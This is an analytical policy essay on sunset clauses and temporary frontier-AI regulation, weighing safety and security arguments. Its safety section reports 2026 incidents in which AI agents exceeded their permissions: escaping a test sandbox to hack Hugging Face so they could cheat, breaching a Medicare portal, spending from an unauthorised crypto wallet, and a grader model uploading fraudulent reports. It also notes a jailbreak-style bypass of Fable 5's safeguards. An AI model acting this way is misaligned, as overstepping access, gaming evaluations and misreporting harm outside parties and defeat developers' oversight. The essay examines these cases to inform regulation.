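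1. The clause should identify which provisions expire and what replaces them. If federal duties end, preemption should normally end on the same day, or developers could be left with no frontier rules at all.
2. The time limit should begin when the duties do. A three-year limit that started with the first required audit would allow six half-yearly audits, instead of four or five. Waiting has value only if evidence arrives in the meantime.
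3. Lawmakers should choose the tests in advance. They could ask whether auditors found serious problems that developers had not disclosed, whether incident reports arrived on time, and what compliance cost.
4. An independent body should evaluate the law and report at least nine months before it expires. CAISI would be a poor choice under the Great American AI Act draft because its own legal basis would be expiring too. Congress's audit office has no such stake.
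5. Renewal should require a separate vote after that report. One Congress can't fully bind the next, so a determined majority could still put the renewal into a larger bill, but it would have to do so openly.
6. The law could allow one short extension, perhaps 90 days, if Congress was still working on a renewal. A second extension should require a new law.
7. The clause should protect unfinished investigations and existing records. When the PATRIOT Act powers lapsed in 2020, the government could still use them in investigations that had begun earlier. Without a similar provision, an AI developer might escape a penalty by delaying a case until the law expired.

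The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have some of these features. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and each renewal would depend on current facts. But the Secretary who imposed the restriction would also decide whether to renew it, and the bill requires no independent evaluation before that decision.

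## Acting before the evidence is in: the value of a temporary rule

Officials deciding whether to renew a rule can look at what happened while it was in force, but those writing the first version have no such record. If they wait for more evidence, people may depend on the technology too heavily to change course by the time they understand it. This problem is often called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

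Early rules often miss their target. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and Winter and Bullock point out that the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Their AI example is California's vetoed SB 1047, whose $100 million cost threshold seemed sensible in the summer of 2024. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

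Late rules may not work at all. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI regulation to lockdowns and border closures, which do the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time the evidence improves, intervening may do less good. The comparison slightly overstates the case for early action, though, because officials in a pandemic usually know that keeping people apart will slow the disease, while AI regulators may not know which restriction would help.

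### Irreversibility and option value

A decision is irreversible if it can't be undone, or if undoing it would be far harder than not making it in the first place. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that the use of chatbots in secondary schools could become irreversible in practice, even if it turned out to harm students' learning.

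Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. A company that holds a model back for three months of testing can still release it afterward. But the delay has option value only if the test results could change the company's decision.

Laws can be hard to undo as well. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. While a temporary restriction lasts, society can still decide against a dangerous technology, and the expiry date makes it easier to return to having no rule.

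### When a temporary rule is worth its cost

A small model shows when such a rule pays for itself. Suppose there is a probability *p* that general-purpose AI carries a hidden hazard that would eventually cause a loss *L*. A temporary rule costs *c*, counting both compliance and delayed benefits. If the hazard exists, the rule has a chance *d* of revealing it in time for people to avert the loss and still enjoy the technology's benefits. The expected saving is *p* × *d* × *L*, so the rule is worth having when:

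*p* > *c*/(*dL*)

If *c* is $5 billion, *d* is 0.5 and *L* is $1 trillion, the threshold is 1%. If the rule stays in force for ten periods at $5 billion each, but officials learn something only in the first, the total cost is $50 billion and the threshold rises to 10%. At a 4% probability of a hazard, the rule is therefore worth its cost for one period but not for ten.

Renewal makes sense while officials are still learning. Suppose there is a 4% probability that the hazard exists, each period gives officials a new 50% chance of finding it if it does, and the damage would come only after the rule had ended. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 2% after one period in which they find nothing, 1.03% after two and 0.5% after three. Congress should therefore renew the rule twice and then let it lapse. If officials only repeated the same tests, they would learn less from the later periods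 and the rule should end sooner.

The model leaves out several things that matter:

- *Discoveries that would have happened anyway.* If researchers already had a 40% chance of finding the hazard and the rule raises it to 50%, the rule adds only 10 points. The threshold is then 5%.
- *False alarms.* Suppose officials have a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a safe technology and destroying benefits worth 500. With the original *d* of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 5.7%.
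- *Protection while the rule is in force.* A rule that prevents accidents as well as revealing hazards is worth more than the formula suggests.
- *The power to act.* A discovery averts nothing if officials have no authority over the model, perhaps because a foreign company built it, or no political support for using that authority.

The model also can't supply *p*, which depends on the evidence about AI's dangers.

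### The precautionary principle

When nobody can estimate *p* or *L* well, some people turn to the precautionary principle. Winter and Bullock reject its strong form, which requires developers to prove safety first, because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. The EU endorses a weaker form that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating, and its code of practice for general-purpose models invokes it. The weaker form is close to the calculation above, but it uses judgment in place of the missing numbers.

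Some scholars want a stricter approach to catastrophes. They argue that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. In the model, an infinite *L* reduces the threshold to zero, which would justify any rule with any chance of helping, whatever its downsides. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so there could be infinite losses on both sides. This answers the argument from infinity well, but it doesn't show that the two chances are equal, and somebody still has to estimate them. Winter and Bullock rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long term, which they admit is almost as rough a guide as the precautionary principle.

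### Why economic models disagree

Economists have built fuller versions of this calculation and reached opposite results, largely because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. People learn about this risk by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best plan is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest. A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance of getting stuck, times the damage from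 being stuck.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming is still about 8%. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%.

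Faster progress slows adoption in the model because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because delay matters less when the eventual benefits are so large. But if the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there, faster progress speeds up adoption. The long delays also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Waiting therefore loses almost nothing at first, and in the 2.6% case no sector switches for about 18 years. Today's AI models are already useful, so delay would lose more.

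Acemoglu and Lensman find that if companies ignore part of the damage they might cause, some temporary ban on the riskiest sectors is better than no regulation. Such a ban is targeted and time-bound, but it applies to uses of AI rather than to frontier developers, and it requires the government to have some idea of which sectors are riskiest.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, a cost of 4. There are two periods, which count equally. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the probability of harm, *p*, was below 25%. But in Gans's model, full adoption in the first period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, and people can then abandon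 it if it is. The expected payoff over both periods is:

(1 − 4*p*) + (1 − *p*) = 2 − 5*p*

If people can reverse adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% probability of harm. This figure follows from the payoff formula in Gans's January 2024 draft, although the draft gives a higher limit because of a sign error. If people can't reverse adoption, the case for speed is much weaker, and they should adopt fully at once only if the probability is below about 14%. Otherwise, they should adopt partially or not at all.

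Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, which people can notice and respond to. It would be very dangerous to learn only through widespread use that a model can help someone start a pandemic. The two economic models are therefore compatible if they describe different harms. Gans's result is a good reason not to hold back ordinary uses until every risk is clear, while Acemoglu and Lensman's fits dangers that researchers can study before release. Gans also warns that delay is useful only if someone does the research in the meantime.

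*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, the regulator knows less than the company and isn't sure how far the company's interests differ from the public's. Scaling up is irreversible, and the company either bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the technology can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it were running the company. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution benefits the public too.

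Among the policies with this guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. That is useful in politics, where promises of future restraint are hard to believe. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it. They also consider the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote in June 2026, before that summer's reports of AI agents escaping from tests.

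### How much risk of extinction is acceptable

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied a starker choice, in which AI speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarizes Jones's finding that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If another dollar means little to someone already rich, faster growth isn't worth much danger. The acceptable risk is far higher if AI also helps people live longer. However, Acemoglu and Lensman note that people in Jones's model learn nothing about the risk over time, so the model can't be used to estimate the value of waiting for evidence.

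Bostrom, a philosopher, takes the possibility of longer lives much further. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, compared with an average of 40 remaining years without it. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people alive today a longer expected life than never launching it when:

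(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is that high because the gain in lifespan is enormous. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching, but developers could also launch later, after more safety research. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. When tests can reveal danger, a launch policy that responds to the results also does better than any fixed delay. A temporary rule with a set end date would need a way to adjust to such results.

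Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, many of whom would die during a long delay. Waiting would not harm future generations comparably, but extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that if their interests count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

### Radical optionality

Governments could also prepare to regulate without restricting much yet. Winter and Bullock call this strategy radical optionality, and they base it on four assumptions:

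1. AI might bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will create, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Competent institutions take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology arrives.

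Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. Governments would hire more experts, test models themselves, and keep private-sector specialists in reserve for emergencies. Companies would have to report sensitive safety information to an agency and could not punish whistleblowers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. In the final version of their essay, quoted in *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026), they urge governments to spend an "extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. The wording in a preview copy was "almost unlimited."

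Rules with such a low *c* are appealing in the small model. If a reporting duty had a *c* of 0.5 and only a 20% chance of revealing the hazard in time, it would still be worthwhile at any hazard probability above 0.25%. But expiry dates suit only part of this strategy. Congress could let a reporting duty lapse after three years, but an agency that had to close and restart every three years would struggle to keep its experts.

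Opponents of regulation worry that an agency with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock take this concern seriously and want elected officials to supervise the agencies closely. They also chose not to recommend broader emergency powers, partly because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They don't think their other proposals could easily be abused. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, supports all of those proposals but is less confident of this, because a determined government can use a power more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

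People who want stricter rules have the opposite complaint, that information alone doesn't stop anything. A government might learn that a model was dangerous and have no legal way to block it, since Winter and Bullock leave out the emergency powers it would need. In a shorter version of the argument published in July, Bullock (2026) accepts that some will find the strategy inadequate but maintains that they should still prefer it to the status quo. That reply is fair if capacity-building comes on top of stronger measures, but weaker if legislators treat it as a substitute.

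Building capacity doesn't settle when to use it, either. Kolt and colleagues found that prominent AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, have procedures for changing the rules but don't specify what information should prompt a change. The researchers don't necessarily consider this a defect, because no legislator can anticipate every case. But this gap makes it easy for opponents of action to answer each new warning by asking for more evidence.

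## The safety argument

Whether an early rule is worth having depends on how likely the hazard is and how much the rule would reduce it. The safety argument for targeted oversight tries to answer both questions with four premises:

1. Frontier models sometimes act in ways their developers neither intend nor predict.
2. The harm can fall on outsiders and could become severe.
3. Competition leads developers to provide too little safety.
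4. Targeted oversight would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

The argument concerns accidents, in which a model does harm that nobody wanted. Deliberate misuse by criminals or governments raises different problems. Until 2026, much of the evidence for the first two premises came from laboratory experiments, but in the summer of that year real companies and government agencies became involved.

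### Premise 1: models act in ways developers neither intend nor predict

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that the company used only internally. As Fortune (2026) reported that month, the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models crossed OpenAI's corporate network, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they were trying to steal information that would help them do well on the test.

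OpenAI clearly didn't intend this. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objected to headlines about a "rogue" agent, saying it had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. That correction is fair, but the premise only requires a model to do something its developer didn't want, not to rebel.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. A developer may reward an imperfect substitute for the real goal, such as a high test score instead of honest work, or a model may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

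The Hugging Face breach looks more like the first kind of failure. OpenAI's investigation found that training may have reinforced some of the behavior, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international report, has suggested a mechanism in which the program that scores a task fails to detect cheating and rewards it, making the model more likely to cheat again.

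The claim that developers can't predict such behavior is weaker. Researchers had warned about this type of failure for years, and OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents communicating and collaborating before the attack. Nobody seems to have predicted the particular target, but the general danger was foreseeable. This supports oversight in one respect, because an auditor can look for a foreseeable problem.

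The breach was not an isolated event. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16. The earliest was from January, and most were from May or June. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model paid for something it needed with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. Both models' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical, but both went ahead. In a third case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

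IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic has admitted to similar escapes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, so critics can't attribute the incidents to such tests.

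These cases may be rare. OpenAI found some of them by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. But the premise is only that models "sometimes" act this way, and the evidence for that is now strong.

### Premise 2: the harm can fall on outsiders and could become severe

The first half of this premise is also easy to support. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but didn't email the responsible agency until September 10. The agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI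 sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

In other cases, outsiders had to discover the problem themselves. Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible. Agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. OpenAI chose not to disclose this because the incident was similar to others it had shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Independent researchers published the evidence in early September. The following week, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more affected websites.

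The harm so far has been small. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. At Hugging Face, the agent gained administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Nobody appears to have been injured in these incidents. Human criminals regularly do worse, so skeptics have good reason to say the damage alone wouldn't justify a new body of law.

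The case for oversight therefore depends on whether the damage could grow. The most serious possibility is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that has the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Most of their examples of such behavior came from laboratory experiments, and their evidence stops at December 2025. They concluded that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

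The summer's events made all three conditions less hypothetical. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced a brief by a panel of 40 experts, Bengio said that the conditions had come together in a real system, outside the laboratory. But given the uncertainty, the panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor assumed that AI systems would remain controllable.

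Researchers who have looked at the wider evidence mostly find that current models fall short of what a severe loss of control would require:

- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that evidence of dangerous capabilities is growing but considers those capabilities insufficient. It takes this judgment from the international report, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations.
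- *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scored models on a combination of misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, below what the study considers a substantial level. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are older than those in the summer's incidents.
- *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed existing evaluations and found only weak support for the scenario. It attributes this to immature testing methods and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

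METR's catalogue supports the same conclusion. In some incidents, agents came close to what they would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment," in which copies of an agent run without the developer's permission. But keeping those copies running despite urgent efforts to shut them down appeared to be well beyond the agents' abilities. METR's October review of Anthropic's models likewise found a low risk of catastrophe mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

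This is reassuring about the present but less so about the next few years. Limited capability protects people only until someone builds a more capable model, which developers are trying to do. But more capable models aren't necessarily more dangerous. In the scoring study, larger models and reasoning models tended to score higher, but among the most capable models, rank no longer followed capability alone. Better training could also make future models more trustworthy. It is plausible to extrapolate from a break-in to a catastrophe, but nobody has shown that a catastrophe is likely.

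### What expert estimates can add

Surveys of experts provide estimates of the risk, but not very dependable ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. A person with consistent beliefs could not consider the second outcome more likely, because it is part of the first. Different people answered each version, but the gap suggests that the wording mattered a great deal.

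Debate didn't lead experts to agree either. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which AI specialists and people with excellent forecasting records exchanged arguments for months. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the forecasters' was 0.38%. Specialists know more about the technology, but people who fear AI may be more likely to specialize in its risks. Both studies predate the 2026 incidents.

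An eightfold disagreement may matter less to the choice of rule than it seems. Suppose that extinction would kill 8 billion people and that each life is worth $10 million. Using the lower estimate, the expected loss is:

0.0038 × 8 billion × $10 million ≈ $304 trillion

A rule costing $5 billion would then be worthwhile if it removed just one part in 60,000 of the risk. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and a badly designed rule could increase the risk by the same amount, for instance by moving development to a less careful company. So a huge potential loss can't justify a rule that has no clear way of helping. When the potential loss is this large, the fourth premise, that oversight would reduce the risk, matters more than agreeing on a precise probability.

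### Premise 3: competition leads developers to provide too little safety

Companies have some reason to prevent accidents, which can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. But much of the harm may fall on other people, and a company that delays a release may lose business to a less careful rival.

Suppose that four more weeks of testing would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, of which the developer would bear $100 million. The delay would cost the developer $300 million, mostly because customers would switch to a competitor, so the developer would skip the tests. But the cost to society might be only $50 million, because customers who switch still get a similar product. If every developer had to run the same tests, few customers would switch. The delay might then cost each company about $50 million, so testing would be in its own interest.

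Competition is only part of the problem in this example. Even a monopolist would ignore the $900 million in harm to others, so it wouldn't run any test that cost it more than $100 million.

Anthropic's changing promises are some of the best evidence of competitive pressure. In 2023, the company committed to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Competition should make this kind of promise the hardest to keep, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals.

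On November 18, signatories of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." They accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the dropped commitments. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The number of signatures shows that distrust is widespread, but of the two, only the withdrawn promise is evidence about how Anthropic's safety work compares with its competitors'.

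A law that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks wouldn't necessarily have preserved that promise. California's SB 53, already in force by February, lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement makes a retreat more visible but doesn't prevent it.

There is also evidence that companies hold back. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The newsletter thezvi reports that OpenAI paused one internal deployment to build better safeguards, and quotes an interview in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "a good time to slow down." OpenAI had stopped training its Astra model for two weeks and put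 a larger training run on hold.

These decisions suggest that companies don't always put speed first, but they had limits. By mid-October, Astra was OpenAI's flagship model. Altman spoke after the company's models had embarrassed it in public, so his example may reflect outside pressure as much as voluntary restraint. In September, OpenAI said that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported. If one of the leading developers thinks the current pace can't safely continue, it is hard to argue that the market already supplies enough safety.

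Some of the missing precautions were ordinary. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic only after the incidents. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue if the companies had applied it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too difficult or impossible. Careless mistakes can happen without competition, so the evidence that companies provide too little safety is stronger than the evidence about why they do. The shortfall itself matters more than its cause in justifying oversight.

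### Premise 4: targeted oversight would reduce the risk at acceptable cost

The incidents are a rough test of the powers that lawmakers have adopted or proposed. The table shows what each power would probably have done if it had been in place and working at the time.

| Power | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Recorded the breach | Shortened the delay by two to four weeks, if the duty applied | Ended OpenAI's silence sooner, if the duty applied |
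| Audit or IVO review | Might have prevented it | Might have prevented it or found it sooner | Might have found it sooner |
| Emergency order | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Reporting deadlines would have helped less than one might expect from the long delays. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and a reporting deadline usually begins only when the company discovers an incident. California's 15-day limit would have moved the notice from September 10 to August 27, and New York's 72-hour limit would have moved it to about August 15. Finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring.

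Even those gains depend on the law covering the incident, and California's probably didn't. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent's quiet break-in to a foreign statistics portal might fit none of these categories. The report would also go to California's emergency services office, which has no particular reason to be the first to learn of a vulnerability in an Australian server. A better reporting rule would cover any unauthorized access to an outside system and require the developer to notify the system's owner directly.

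Audits had a better chance of preventing harm. An IVO reading OpenAI's records could have noticed that monitoring didn't cover every training run. With lucky timing, it could also have seen the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. If the signs appeared four weeks before the breach and the IVO reported every 26 weeks, the chance of a report falling within that period would be only about 15%. A periodic review can catch a lasting weakness, such as incomplete monitoring, more easily than a sudden change in behavior.

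Oversight can reveal a weakness without revealing how to fix it. After the incidents, OpenAI blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. An earlier rule requiring this might well have prevented the Medicare breach, but the Hugging Face test environment already lacked direct internet access. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents. Developers also need to stop rewarding models for cheating, and nobody yet has a dependable way to do that. An auditor can ask whether a company is trying to find one but can't provide it.

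The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not have helped in any of these cases, because none of the incidents posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power could still be useful in an emergency, but the 2026 incidents provide no evidence that officials would recognize one in time, and the law would give them little authority over the smaller failures that might precede it.

Skeptics expect oversight to produce mostly paperwork, and some evidence supports them. Several frontier laws require companies to publish and follow documents that the companies write themselves. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders can't judge whether the framework would have caught any problems. Reports also have little value unless someone competent is ready to read them, and OpenAI's email to Australia sat unread in an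 inbox.

Still, the premise's claim about cost is fairly strong for reporting. OpenAI already searches its records and publishes cases, so a duty to do so promptly would add little expense for a company of its size. Audits would cost more, and they are worth it only if auditors find problems that companies have missed or would prefer to ignore. No audit regime for frontier AI has run long enough to show whether they do.

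OpenAI's reason for not disclosing the wiki incident was that it resembled earlier ones. A mandatory rule could require companies to report such incidents anyway. If OpenAI has fixed the problem, similar reports should become rarer, but outsiders can check that only if the company can't choose which repeat incidents to leave out. Researchers may learn nothing new from a twentieth similar report about why agents misbehave, but outsiders would still need it to track how often the problem occurs.

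## The security argument: misuse, theft and competition between states

The security argument for oversight is about harm that people cause deliberately. A criminal might ask an agent to break into a website, for example, whereas an agent that does so to cheat on a test is acting unasked. The argument usually makes three claims without separating them: criminals and governments can misuse models, thieves can steal a model's weights, and the country with the best AI gains power over the others.

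The claims about misuse and theft favor oversight, because other people bear most of the damage when a developer sells access to attackers or loses its model weights to them. People on both sides use the claim about competition between states. Someone who expects AI to decide wars may want the government to guard the best models closely, or to stay out of the developers' way.

### Mythos and the June order

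Anthropic began a restricted release of its Mythos model on April 7, 2026. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organizations got access through its Project Glasswing program so they could test their own products before attackers did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

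The White House then considered reviewing models before release, which CSIS describes as a first for this administration. While officials argued about that, CAISI expanded its voluntary testing. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This shows what a model can do, but it also gives more people access to its most dangerous version.

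President Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of" America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Accounts of the abandoned draft conflict. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing, while The Washington Times (2026) reported that the draft framed its prescreening as voluntary. If the second account is right, the administration may never have put its interest in mandatory review into a written rule.

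The order that Trump signed on June 2 is only three pages long. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Its main provisions on frontier models are these:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their ability to attack and defend computer systems.
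- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
- Nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance.

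The order uses a capability trigger, which avoids the problem of outdated compute thresholds. But the threshold is classified, so developers have to ask whether their model meets it. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order also has no expiry date.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August and decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wouldn't name the participating companies, though the agency wants access to "all" models. Secrecy is easier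 to justify for the tests than for the rules. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it could have reasons to withhold a newly discovered flaw from the clearinghouse.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before any foreign national could use either one. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

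The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is relevant because a bypass adds to the danger only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere.

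The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Three of its advisory opinions had found that using software remotely wasn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to grant the power the letter relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes whether such access is an export as an unsettled question.

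On June 26, the government exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

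The directive was narrow and brief, naming one company and two models and lasting 18 days, but it removed a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also set no condition that the company could meet to restore the product. Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wants a statute that provides this power through a transparent process based on technical facts.

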